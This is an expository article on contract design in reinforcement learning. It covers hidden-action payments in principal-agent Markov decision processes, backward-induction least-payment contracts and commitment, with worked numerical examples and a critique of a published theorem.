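# Contract Design in Reinforcement Learning: Paying a Far-Sighted Agent for Results When Its Actions Are Hidden

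## Hidden actions, payment by results and Markov decision processes

Contract design in reinforcement learning is the study of how to pay someone for a long task when the payer can see the results but not the work. One party, the principal, wants the task done and receives what it yields. The other, the agent, does the task and bears the cost of each action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an internet platform that earns money from content but has to let creators decide what to make. The subject takes its account of payment under hidden action from contract theory, a branch of economics, and its model of the task from reinforcement learning, the study of how to act well over many steps in an uncertain environment.

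Much of the economics is already present when the task lasts a single step.

### The one-step problem

The standard one-step model goes back to Bengt Holmström (1979) and to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983). In the version given in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the agent picks one action from a finite list. Each action has a cost, which the agent bears, and a probability for each of several outcomes. Each outcome has a value to the principal, who sees the outcome but not the action.

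A contract lists a payment for each outcome. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it. If the agent accepts, he chooses an action and bears its cost. The action determines the probability of each outcome, and the principal pays the amount listed for the outcome that occurs. For example, a brand that hires someone to post about its products might pay by the number of views or sales, since it cannot see how much care went into the post.

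Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The agent bears the cost while the principal gets the reward, so without a suitable contract he takes the action that costs him least. She knows his costs and the odds that go with each action, and the only thing she does not know is which action he took. In an auction, by contrast, the seller does not know what the goods are worth to the bidders. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) classes auctions as problems of hidden type and contracts as problems of hidden action.

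Both parties in this model are risk neutral, meaning they care only about expected amounts. The agent's utility is his expected payment minus the cost of his action, and the principal's is her expected reward minus the expected payment. The payment cancels when the two utilities are added, so the parties' joint gain, which economists call welfare, is the expected reward minus the cost of the action. A contract therefore affects both which action the agent chooses and how the parties divide the resulting gain.

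Under limited liability, the principal can pay the agent but can never collect from him, so no payment in the contract is negative. The agent is also free to stay out. One could write this as a separate participation constraint, but it is simpler to include a zero-cost action among his choices. Since no payment is negative, this action gives him a payoff of at least zero, and his best action gives him at least as much.

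### The least-payment contract

Suppose the principal has settled on an action *a* that she would like the agent to take. The cheapest contract that gets it is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which one minimises a linear expression under linear inequalities and for which fast algorithms exist. Write P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o under action a, t(o) for the payment on that outcome and c(a) for the cost. The program is:

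minimise Σₒ P(o | a) t(o)

subject to Σₒ P(o | a) t(o) − c(a) ≥ Σₒ P(o | a′) t(o) − c(a′) for every other action a′,

and t(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o.

The first line is the expected payment when the agent takes *a*. The second is incentive compatibility, which requires that *a* leave the agent at least as well off as any other action. The third is limited liability. With n actions and m outcomes, the program has m unknown payments and n − 1 comparisons between *a* and the other actions. The principal solves one program for each action, subtracts the minimum expected payment from that action's expected reward, and picks the action with the largest difference. The literature usually credits this procedure to Grossman and Hart.

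An example from Dütting and colleagues has three actions and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Solving the three programs gives the last two columns.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Agent's cost | Expected reward | Least expected payment | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
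| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The principal can get the agent to take action 2 by paying only what it costs him. She pays 1 if the outcome is worth 1 or 7, and since the free action never leads to either outcome, he earns nothing by taking it. Her best contract for action 3 pays 3 on the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 2.5, which is 0.5 more than his cost. She cannot avoid the extra 0.5, because under the same contract he could take action 2, receive 3 half the time and make 0.5 after his cost. The excess of the expected payment over the cost is called the agent's rent.

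She also pays nothing for the outcome worth 1, although she values it. That outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so paying for it would encourage him to take action 2 instead. If she offered 1 for the middle outcome and 3 for the best one, he would take action 2 and she would keep only 2. The payments depend on what she can infer about the action from each outcome, and an outcome's value to her matters only when she decides which action she wants him to take. Dütting and colleagues point out that in larger problems an optimal contract can therefore pay less for a better outcome, and that it is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities and costs used to compute it. Partly for these reasons they give much attention to linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. In the example no linear contract leaves her more than 3.

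Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that the actions no contract can induce are exactly those whose outcome probabilities the agent could reproduce by mixing other actions at a lower average cost. Whatever the principal pays for each result, the mixture earns the agent the same expected pay and costs him less.

Two assumptions matter later. First, the smallest payment that induces the intended action typically leaves the agent indifferent between it and another action, and he is usually assumed to choose the one the principal prefers. This makes little difference in theory, because a tiny increase in the payment would make him strictly prefer the intended action. Second, the calculation treats the probabilities and costs as known.

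### Two actions and two outcomes

The program has a solution that fits on one line when there are only two actions and two outcomes. Let the costly action cost c₁ and succeed with probability p₁, and let the cheaper one cost c₀ and succeed with the lower probability p₀. Write t for the payment on success and f for the payment on failure. The agent prefers the costly action when

p₁t + (1 − p₁)f − c₁ ≥ p₀t + (1 − p₀)f − c₀,

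which rearranges to

(p₁ − p₀)(t − f) ≥ c₁ − c₀.

Only the gap between the two payments affects his choice. Anything the principal pays on failure she has to match on success, so she sets f to zero and makes the inequality hold exactly, provided the cheaper action is free:

t = (c₁ − c₀) / (p₁ − p₀).

The payment on success equals the difference in cost between the two actions divided by the difference in their probabilities of success. With only two outcomes, paying only for success stays optimal even when the agent has more than two actions. If failure is also worth nothing, the optimal contract amounts to a fixed share of the reward, as *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) notes.

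*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. The costly action costs 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the other action is free and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, about 1.56, to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. The rule gives a payment of 0.8 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1 on success. The agent then expects to receive 0.9 and spends 0.8, so his rent is 0.1. The principal expects a reward of 0.9 × 14/9 = 1.4 and keeps 0.5 after paying the agent.

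If she could pay for the action itself, she would reimburse the 0.8 and keep 0.6. If she paid nothing, he would take the free action and she would keep 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.156. The contract therefore leaves her much better off than paying nothing. But because the action is hidden, she keeps 0.1 less than if she could pay for it directly, and the agent gets all of that 0.1 as rent.

When the less costly action is free, the rent is p₀t, which is what the agent would expect to earn by taking that action. The rent grows quickly as the free action becomes more likely to succeed. If its chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the payment on success rises to 4/3, the rent rises to 0.4, and the principal's share falls to 0.2. She would now get 0.3 × 14/9, about 0.467, by paying nothing, so she stops inducing the costly action. The costly action still produces more in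 total, 0.6 against 0.467, but she could secure that joint gain only by paying the agent the 0.4 rent.

Limited liability is as responsible for this as the hidden action. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent. In the original example, she would charge him 0.6 up front and let him keep the 14/9 if he succeeds. He would then choose the costly action because he keeps every gain from it, and he would expect 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0. She would have the full 0.6 without seeing what he did. Contract theorists regard this solution as trivial and unrealistic because it makes the party with less money carry all the risk. They usually exclude it by either forbidding negative payments or assuming that the agent dislikes risk. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) treats the two assumptions as playing the same role. The work on contracts in Markov decision processes forbids negative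 payments.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task that takes many steps under uncertainty. At each step, the task is in a state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what may happen next, and the agent picks an action. The action brings an immediate reward or cost. The next state is random, and its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the "Markov" property. One run of the task is called an episode, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. Some authors let the task go on forever and give later rewards less weight.

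A policy is a rule that names an action for each state at each step. To judge a policy one uses its value function, the expected total reward from a given state onwards if the agent follows the policy to the end. For a policy π, a reward r and transition probabilities P, the value at step h satisfies

Vₕ(s) = rₕ(s, π(s)) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, π(s)) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the value after the last step is zero. In words, the value of a state is what the agent gets now plus the average value of where he lands. One can therefore fill in the values from the last step backwards.

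The numbers from Ivanov and colleagues come from a small MDP with a starting state followed by a left and a right state. In each of the three, the agent faces the choice described above between the costly action that probably succeeds and the free one that probably fails. Without payments, he takes the free action everywhere and his value is zero in every state. The principal's expected value under this policy is about 0.156 from either of the later states and 0.311 from the start. If he instead took the costly action everywhere, her value from the start would be 2.8 and his would be −1.6. Their combined value would be 1.2, far above the 0.311 they get together when he takes the free action, so both could gain if she found the right payments.

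### Adding a principal

Wu and colleagues' principal-agent Markov decision process (PAMDP) splits the reward of an ordinary MDP between two parties. It has the usual states, actions, horizon, initial distribution and transition probabilities, but the principal receives an expected reward rₕ(s, a) and the agent bears a cost cₕ(s, a). Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The next state now serves as the outcome. In state s at step h, a contract is a list of nonnegative payments xₕ(s, s′), one for each possible next state s′. A contract policy specifies a contract for every state and step.

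An episode opens with a random initial state, which both parties see. The principal commits to a contract policy for the whole episode and the agent chooses an action policy in response. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes an action aₕ and bears the cost cₕ(sₕ, aₕ).
2. The next state sₕ₊₁ follows at random, and both parties see it.
3. The principal receives a reward ιₕ(sₕ, sₕ₊₁) and pays the agent xₕ(sₕ, sₕ₊₁).
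4. The principal learns which action the agent took.

At step h, the principal's utility is ιₕ(sₕ, sₕ₊₁) − xₕ(sₕ, sₕ₊₁), and the agent's is xₕ(sₕ, sₕ₊₁) − cₕ(sₕ, aₕ). The reward ιₕ depends on the next state, and its average over the possible next states is the expected reward rₕ(s, a).

Both parties know the state at the start and end of each step. When the principal pays, she does not know which action the agent took in between, and she cannot deduce it because several actions can lead to the same next state. Ivanov and colleagues note that if each action led with certainty to a different outcome, the outcome would reveal the action and the hidden-action problem would vanish.

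Each party cares about the expected sum over the episode. From state s at step h onwards, the principal's value and the agent's value are

Vₕ(s) = E Σ (r − x) and Uₕ(s) = E Σ (x − c),

where E stands for the expectation and the sums run over the remaining steps. The payments cancel as before, so V + U is the expected reward minus the expected cost of the agent's policy, whatever the contracts. With H = 1 all of this collapses into the one-step problem. With a longer horizon something new enters, because the agent maximises the whole of U and may accept a loss now to reach a state that pays better later.

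At about the same time, Ivanov and colleagues published a model they describe as nearly identical to this one. In their model, the principal pays by outcome, and the outcome then determines the next state, possibly with further randomness. The two models differ mostly in notation.

### What the set-up assumes

The most basic assumption is that both parties see every state. This lets the contract base payments on the state, since neither party could dispute a fact both have observed. Wu and colleagues leave open the case where either party sees the state only in part, and remark that planning is known to be intractable there. Because each payment depends on the next state, the state reached after the final action affects the last payment, whereas in an ordinary MDP it makes no difference.

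The principal's reward must depend on the agent's action only through the next state. If two actions led to the same next state but gave her even slightly different rewards, she could infer the action from her reward and pay accordingly, and there would be no moral hazard. Wu and colleagues argue that the restriction loses no generality, because the reward can always be included in the description of the state. That seems mathematically right, but in an application it means that the states have to include every measurement the principal takes of the work.

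In the part of their paper on learning, Wu and colleagues cap each payment at a fixed amount η. They defend the cap as practical because it limits the risk to both sides, but concede that it may rule out the best contract. By the cost-over-probability rule, an action that costs 0.8 more than the alternative needs a payment of 1 on success if it raises the chance of success by 0.8, a payment of 8 if it raises it by 0.1, and a payment of 80 if it raises it by 0.01. Whatever the cap, there are actions that raise the chance of success too little for the principal to induce them, however valuable success is. If the costs and probabilities have finite precision, one can set η high enough to include the optimal contract, though it may have to be very high.

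Wu and colleagues ensure participation by giving the agent an idle action in every state, which costs him nothing and earns the principal no reward. He can then guarantee himself a payoff of at least zero from any point onwards, so he has no reason to refuse the contract. Like the zero-cost action in the one-step problem, this assumes that the agent's time is worth nothing elsewhere. If he had a better offer, the principal would have to count the value of that offer among the agent's costs or impose the participation constraint explicitly.

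Readers are most likely to question the fourth move in each step, in which the principal is assumed to learn the action after she has paid. This doesn't affect the best contract when she already knows the probabilities and costs, because payments depend only on the next state, but when she has to learn them it lets her match each action to its results. Wu and colleagues give the example of a platform that surveys its creators about how long they worked. They argue that the creators have no reason to lie as long as their pay does not depend on the answers. This is convincing for a single episode, but a principal who is learning will use today's answers to set tomorrow's payments, so an agent who expects to return could profit from lying. The argument therefore relies on another assumption in the paper, that each agent can be treated as appearing only once, or as too small a part of the traffic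 to influence what the principal learns. As a fallback, Wu and colleagues suggest that she could repeat the same contract policy until the pattern of next states reveals the action, though this would take more episodes.

Lastly, the principal in the PAMDP announces all her contracts before the episode begins. Wu and colleagues hold that this timing makes no difference, because she moves first and can predict how the agent will respond. They are plainly correct when there is a single step, but the claim needs more care when there are several, because she may benefit from promising a payment that she would rather not make once the earlier work is done.

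### Policy teaching and reward shaping

The idea of paying an agent to behave differently in an MDP is older than the PAMDP. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied an interested party, such as a teacher with gold stars, who adds incentives to the states of an infinite-horizon MDP so that the agent will choose a policy she prefers. Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected total cannot exceed a limit. She can observe the agent's actions but does not know his reward function, and most of the paper is about how she can learn it. She guesses a reward function, offers the incentives that would be best if the guess were right, watches what he does and discards every reward function that his behaviour contradicts. Zhang and Parkes contrast their work with principal-agent theory, which they describe as dealing mainly with hidden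 actions, mostly in simpler environments and with known preferences.

Policy teaching, like the PAMDP, pays the agent according to where he ends up. Zhang and Parkes attach their incentives to states, and the interested party observes the agent's actions only to learn about him. Wu and colleagues do much the same. In the PAMDP, however, a payment can depend on both the state the agent left and the state he reached, and the contract can change from step to step.

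In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), the principal pays for actions directly. She chooses a bonus for each state-action pair, with a budget that limits the sum of all bonuses offered, and the agent adds the bonuses to his own rewards. In one example, the budget is 1, and without bonuses the agent follows a path worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal. Her favorite path is worth 5 to her but only 6 to him, so she would need to offer a bonus of 2 to move him there. With a bonus of 1, she can move him to a third path, worth 7 to him before the bonus and 3.5 to her.

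Because the bonus depends on the action itself, the principal never pays for a lucky outcome. Wu and colleagues treat the one-step version as an easy special case of their own problem. The principal offers the agent exactly his cost for the action she wants and nothing for any other, so his rent is zero. This is the case in the worked example above where she keeps 0.6.

The other difference is that in both forerunners the budget is a hard limit, and what the principal spends within it does not reduce her utility. In the PAMDP there is no overall budget, and every payment reduces her utility. This changes the kind of problem she faces. Suppose that chance sends the agent to one of many places, and that in each place she can buy a service of a certain value at a certain price. If her budget cannot cover them all, she has to find the most valuable bundle it can cover. This is the knapsack problem,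 which is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm for it is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Both earlier papers prove their problems hard by a reduction of this kind. If each purchase is instead subtracted from her profit, she can decide on each place separately and buy wherever the value exceeds the price.

Researchers have handled the budget limit in several ways. Zhang and Parkes use mixed integer programming to solve instances of moderate size, with about 20 states and 5 actions. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, fix the agent's target policy in advance, so a single linear program suffices if his reward is known. Ben-Porat and colleagues use approximation. For tree-shaped MDPs, their algorithm matches the best result possible within a given budget by exceeding that budget by an arbitrarily small fraction, and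 they have a second algorithm for finite-horizon processes without randomness. Removing the limit had not been shown to make policy teaching easy. In 2008, Zhang and Parkes listed as open the case where the interested party has no spending limit and maximises her reward net of what she pays.

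## Computing the cheapest payments when the agent plans ahead

The principal in a PAMDP has no budget to divide among the states, so she can design the contract for each state separately. But she cannot treat each state as a one-step problem, because the agent's choice in one state depends on what she will pay him in the states that may follow. Wu and colleagues therefore start at the last step and work backwards, much as one computes the value function of an ordinary MDP.

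### Why the one-step payment can fail

At the last step the agent has no later steps to plan for, so the one-step contract works unchanged. At earlier steps, he also cares about which state comes next. Suppose a contractor who succeeds at a first job gets another routine job, while one who fails has to do a difficult repair. The principal wants the repair done well but cannot see how hard he works at it, so she has to pay him some rent on top of his cost. If the repair pays a higher rent than the routine job, he has a reason to fail at the first job. A payment just large enough to persuade him to work hard if the first job were the only one is now too small. He may even choose to earn less at this step because slacking makes the repair more likely.

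The difficulty arises because the agent's rent, the pay he expects beyond the cost of his actions, differs between states. High pay for the repair would not tempt him if it only covered his cost. If the principal could pay for actions directly, she would reimburse his cost at every step and he would expect no rent in any state, so the one-step contract would be right throughout. Wu and colleagues point out that hidden actions can leave the agent with positive utility, which is why he may give something up now to reach a better state.

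Write Uₕ₊₁(s′) for the agent's continuation value, which is the utility he expects from the next state s′ onwards. When he chooses an action in state s at step h, what he stands to gain from each possible next state is the payment for reaching it plus his continuation value there. The incentive constraint for an action *a* becomes

Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) [xₕ(s, s′) + Uₕ₊₁(s′)] − cₕ(s, a) ≥ Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a′) [xₕ(s, s′) + Uₕ₊₁(s′)] − cₕ(s, a′)

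for every other action a′, where the sums run over the next states. The only change from the one-step constraint is the term Uₕ₊₁(s′) next to the payment.

With two actions and two next states, one can again solve for the payments. Keep c₁ and p₁ for the cost and success probability of the costly action and c₀ and p₀ for those of the cheaper one, and write U_S and U_F for the agent's continuation values after success and failure. He prefers the costly action when the payment on success, t, exceeds the payment on failure, f, by enough:

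t − f ≥ (c₁ − c₀) / (p₁ − p₀) + U_F − U_S.

The first term on the right is the one-step payment. The rest is a correction for how much more the agent values being in the failure state than in the success state. If his prospects are equally good in both states, the correction is zero and the one-step payment is right, however large his future rents are. If he is better off after success, the principal can pay less now because the prospect of reaching the better state already gives him some incentive to take the costly action. However, the payment can't go below zero. If U_S exceeds U_F by more than the one-step payment, the agent takes the costly action without being paid, and the principal would have to pay him for failing if she wanted him to take the free action.

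One can also leave the payments alone and subtract from each action's cost the continuation value the agent expects after taking it. The contract problem in a single state is then exactly the one-step problem with these net costs in place of the original costs. Ivanov and colleagues write their linear program this way, combining everything the agent expects from an action, apart from the immediate payment, into a single number.

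If payments can be as large as necessary, the agent's foresight changes how much the principal must pay to induce an action but not whether the principal can induce it. Hermalin and Katz's test compares an action with mixtures of other actions that produce the same outcome probabilities. Such a mixture also gives the agent the same expected continuation value, so that value cancels and only the immediate costs matter, as in the one-step problem. If payments are capped, a higher rent in the wrong state may raise the required payment above the cap.

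### The least payment for a fixed plan

Suppose for now that the principal has already decided which action she wants in every state at every step, and only has to find the cheapest contracts that get the agent to follow this plan. Let R be the total reward she expects under the plan and C the total cost he expects to bear. The two players' values add up to R − C, so V = R − C − U. Since the plan fixes both R and C, she maximises her own value by making the agent's as small as his incentives allow. This also minimises the expected total payment, which is C + U. (Wu and colleagues write C − U in one sentence, but their formula for the least payment has the correct sign.)

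She starts with the last step. In each state she solves the linear program for the action in the plan and records the agent's resulting utility. She then moves back one step, puts those utilities into the constraints as continuation values, solves the programs for that step and records his utility again. If she also wants to know what the plan will cost her, she can keep a running total ζ of the expected payments, which starts at zero after the last step:

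ζₕ(s) = Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, πₕ(s)) [xₕ(s, s′) + ζₕ₊₁(s′)].

Wu and colleagues call this set of calculations the least-payment Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, whose name attaches to recursions of this kind.

The principal can minimise each step's payment separately, keeping every later rent as low as the plan permits, without raising her total expected cost. Paying the agent more than necessary in a later state would strengthen his incentive to reach it, which could let her pay less earlier. But she can create the same incentive at the same expected cost by adding that amount to the current payment for reaching that state.

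In principle she could repeat this for every plan and keep the most profitable one, but even a small problem with 5 states, 3 actions and 3 steps has 3¹⁵ plans, or about 14 million.

### Choosing the actions as well

Wu and colleagues avoid searching over plans in their Theorem 1 by working backwards and choosing the action and the contract together. Both players' values are zero after the last step. Then, for each step from H back to 1 and each state s, the principal calculates the following.

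1. *The agent's action value.* Under a contract x, the agent's expected utility from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards is

   Wₕ(s, a; x) = Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) [x(s′) + Uₕ₊₁(s′)] − cₕ(s, a).

2. *The least-payment contract for each action.* For every action *a*, she finds the nonnegative payments x that minimise Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) x(s′), subject to Wₕ(s, a; x) ≥ Wₕ(s, a′; x) for every other action a′. Call the solution xₕ(s; a). If the program has no solution, no contract induces the action, and she drops it.

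3. *The principal's action value.* If she induces *a* as cheaply as possible, she can expect

   Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) [Vₕ₊₁(s′) − xₕ(s; a)(s′)].

4. *The choice of action.* She picks the action with the highest Qₕ(s, a) and offers the contract that goes with it.

5. *The new values.* Her value Vₕ(s) is the Q of the chosen action, and the agent's value Uₕ(s) is the W of that action under the chosen contract. Both go into the calculations for the step before.

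The agent's continuation value belongs in the second calculation because it affects what he will do for a given payment. Once the principal has chosen which action to induce, she can no longer affect the probabilities of the next states, so she can ignore her own continuation value and simply pay as little as possible. Her continuation value matters when she compares actions, since an action that earns her little now may still be the best one to induce if it leads to states that are profitable for her.

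The backward pass therefore has to compute two numbers for each state, whereas an ordinary MDP needs only one. Wu and colleagues prove the result by induction. The last step is an ordinary one-step contract problem, which the linear programs solve. For an earlier step, suppose the principal has already worked out the contracts for all later steps and the agent's best replies to them. Those contracts depend only on the state and the step, so the agent's expected utility from s′ onwards is Uₕ₊₁(s′), whatever he did to get there. W is therefore his full utility from each action, and the constraints hold exactly when the intended action is a best reply. For any given action, the reward and the principal's expected future utility are fixed, so the lowest expected payment gives her the highest utility. She then chooses the action with the highest Q value, so her contract at step h is the best available,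 given the contracts that follow.

The procedure solves one linear program for each combination of state, action and step, S × A × H in total. Each program has at most S unknown payments and A − 1 constraints comparing the intended action with the alternatives. Wu and colleagues allow for on the order of A² constraints, more than the program needs. The problem with 14 million plans requires 45 programs with two such constraints each. The total time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

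### Two steps by hand

In Ivanov and colleagues' small MDP, the agent chooses between the same two actions in each of the three states. One action costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the other is free and succeeds with probability 0.1. Each success is worth 14/9 to the principal. From the start state, success leads to the left state and failure leads to the right one.

The calculation begins with the two successor states, where the one-step contract applies. The principal pays the agent 1 on success, which gives the agent a rent of 0.1 and leaves the principal with 0.5.

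At the start, the agent's continuation value is 0.1 after either success or failure, so it cancels out and the payment on success is again 1. The principal expects to keep 0.5 from each step, for a total of 1.0. If she paid nothing at the first step, she would get 0.156 + 0.5, or about 0.656. The agent's total utility is 0.2, so together they get the full joint gain of 1.2.

If the task in the failure state is instead a difficult repair, the costly action there costs 2.4 and success is worth 3.4, with the same probabilities as before. To induce the costly action, the principal has to pay 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 on success. The agent's expected utility from the repair is then 0.9 × 3 − 2.4 = 0.3, and the principal keeps 0.9 × (3.4 − 3) = 0.36. She would get 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.34 by paying nothing, so inducing the costly action is still slightly better for her. The success state still gives the agent 0.1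 and the principal 0.5.

The agent is now better off by 0.2 after failing at the first step, so the payment for success there has to rise from 1 to 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The table compares this payment with lower ones. The agent's figures cover both steps.

| Payment for success at the start | Agent's utility from costly action | Agent's utility from free action | His choice | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
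| 0 | −0.68 | 0.28 | free | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | free | 0.430 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | free | 0.420 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | costly | 0.806 |

With the payment of 1.2, the principal expects to keep 0.9 × (14/9 − 1.2) = 0.32 from the first step. From the second step she expects 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.486, for a total of 0.806.

If she keeps paying 1, the agent takes the free action and fails nine times out of ten. Her total is then 0.1 × (14/9 − 1) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.430. This is 0.1 less than if she had paid nothing at the start, because she still pays 1 when he succeeds by luck. If she had assumed he looked only at the current step, she would have expected the payment of 1 to give her a total of 0.986.

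In the row for 1.1, the agent chooses the free action even though it earns him less at the first step. The costly action would earn him 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.19 at that step, and the free action earns him only 0.11. But the free action also raises his expected utility from the second step from 0.12 to 0.28, a gain of 0.16, which exceeds the 0.08 he gives up.

We can check the final result by adding the two players' shares, which should equal the expected reward minus the expected cost. In the changed problem with the payment of 1.2, the expected reward is 2.966 and the expected cost is 1.76, so the joint gain is 1.206. The agent gets 0.4 and the principal gets 0.806, which add up to the same total. Compared with the base case, the repair raises the joint gain by only 0.006 but doubles the agent's share.

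If the difficult task comes after success instead of failure, the agent prefers the success state by 0.2, so the first payment falls to 0.8. He gets 0.2 in total, as in the base case, and the principal gets 1.054. She still pays him a rent of 0.3 for the difficult task, but the prospect of that rent now encourages him to work at the first step.

### What the method needs

To calculate the payments, the principal must know the agent's costs and the transition probabilities. The incentive constraints use the probabilities the agent believes, while the expected payment uses the true ones. These are normally the same, but *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent's beliefs to be mistaken. The backward induction is otherwise unchanged. The principal therefore needs to know what the agent believes about the environment, which is a stronger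 requirement than knowing the environment herself.

One-step contracts are already sensitive to small errors, and with several steps an error about a late state also affects earlier payments. Suppose the principal in the changed example estimates the agent's rent on the repair at 0.29 instead of 0.3. She then offers 1.19 at the start, and he takes the free action. Her total falls from 0.806 to about 0.411 because of a 0.01 error about a state that the agent would seldom reach if he worked hard.

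The principal's total is just as sensitive to how the agent breaks ties. The least-payment contracts in the example leave him indifferent in all three states, and her total of 0.806 assumes that he always chooses the action she prefers. If he always chose the free action, his utility would still be 0.4, but hers would fall to about 0.077. The usual remedy is a very small extra payment, such as adding 0.01 to the payment for success in every state. The agent would then strictly prefer the costly action each time, and her total would fall by only 0.018, to 0.788. The assumption is therefore fairly harmless when she knows the numbers.

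The extra payments also raise the agent's continuation values, so the principal generally has to recompute the earlier contracts. Here the payments raise the agent's value by 0.009 in both successor states, so the difference between the two values stays at 0.2.

Extra payments can also protect the principal against errors in her estimates, but the less the outcomes reveal about the action, the larger these payments must be. With two outcomes, if she underestimates the attraction of the free action by ε, she must add ε / (p₁ − p₀) to the payment for success. This is 1.25ε in the example, but it would be 100ε if the costly action raised the chance of success by only 0.01. Ivanov and colleagues call this use of extra payments nudging, and show that it can keep the principal's loss within a bound that depends on the errors in both players' estimated values and on how much the outcome probabilities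 of different actions overlap.

The backward pass also limits what the principal can promise, because at each state she offers the contract that is best for her from that step onwards. When she decides whether to induce the costly action on the repair, she compares 0.36 with 0.34 and ignores how the agent's rent there will affect the first payment. Her contracts and the agent's replies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best reply to the other's from every state onwards. Neither player relies on a threat that would leave it worse off if carried out.

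Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the procedure finds the best contract policy the principal could announce at the beginning of the episode. Their induction doesn't establish this, because it optimizes each contract with the later ones held fixed. A later contract that is slightly worse for the principal at that point might reduce an earlier payment by more than it costs her. Unlike the backward pass, a search over all 14 million plans in the larger problem would account for that saving.

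A hardness result is also evidence against the stronger claim. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) consider a principal who can commit to her policy in advance. They prove that if her contracts may depend only on the current state and step, it is NP-hard even to get within a certain fixed percentage of the best result. It would therefore be surprising if a polynomial-time backward pass always found the best such policy. Bollini and colleagues read the papers by Wu and colleagues and by Ivanov and colleagues as looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the induction supports that reading. On that reading, the 0.806 in the changed example is correct, but a principal who could commit to a later contract might get more.

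## Committing to future payments and making them depend on the past

In the changed example, the principal pays for a good repair because this leaves her 0.02 better off than paying nothing. But the agent's rent from the repair also raises what she must pay him at the first step. If she could commit in advance to paying nothing for the repair, she would give up the 0.02 in a state that a hard-working agent seldom reaches, and she could pay him less for success at the first step.

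She can do this only if she can commit in advance. The backward pass finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out such a refusal. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, she announces all her contracts at the outset and keeps to them, even those she would later prefer to change. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the difference with their small MDP, where the gain is easy to calculate.

### Refusing to pay after a failure

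In the base example, the principal's best contract in either later state pays 1 for success and gives the agent a rent of 0.1. Suppose she announces that she will still pay 1 in the success state but nothing in the failure state. The agent will then take the free action after a failure, so his continuation values are U_F = 0 and U_S = 0.1. The payment for success at the start has to be at least

0.8 / (0.9 − 0.1) + U_F − U_S = 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9.

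Her total becomes

0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9) + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.156 = 0.59 + 0.45 + 0.016 = 1.056,

up from 1.0. The refusal costs her 0.344 in the failure state, but the task gets there only one time in ten when the agent works hard, so the expected cost is 0.034. In return she saves 0.1 on the first payment nine times out of ten, which is worth 0.09.

The gain is much larger in the changed example. The agent no longer earns a rent of 0.3 on the repair, and the first payment falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The principal loses only 0.002 in expectation from the refusal and saves 0.27. Her total is 0.59 + 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 1.074, a third more than the 0.806 she had before.

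| | Payment for success at the start | Agent's total | Principal's total | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, best contract in every state | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| Base, no pay after failure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.056 | 1.156 |
| Changed, best contract in every state | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.806 | 1.206 |
| Changed, no pay after failure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.074 | 1.174 |

In both cases the agent loses more than the principal gains, because the agent no longer does some work that was worth doing in the failure state.

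The principal cannot reduce the agent's total below 0.1 if he is to take the costly action at the start. He will choose that action only if success leaves him at least 1 better off than failure, counting both the payment and his prospects. His prospects after failure cannot be worse than zero, so his total is at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1.

### What the backward pass solves

The base example provides a test of Theorem 1, in which Wu and colleagues claim that the backward pass finds the best contract policy the principal could announce in advance. They call the value of that policy V\*. The policy that pays 0.9 at the start, 1 in the success state and nothing in the failure state is one of those she may choose, since its payments are nonnegative and depend only on the state and the step. It gives her 1.056, and the backward pass gives her 1.0, so the theorem is false for the problem as stated.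 (Halving every amount brings the example within Wu and colleagues' limits on rewards and costs and leaves the comparison intact.)

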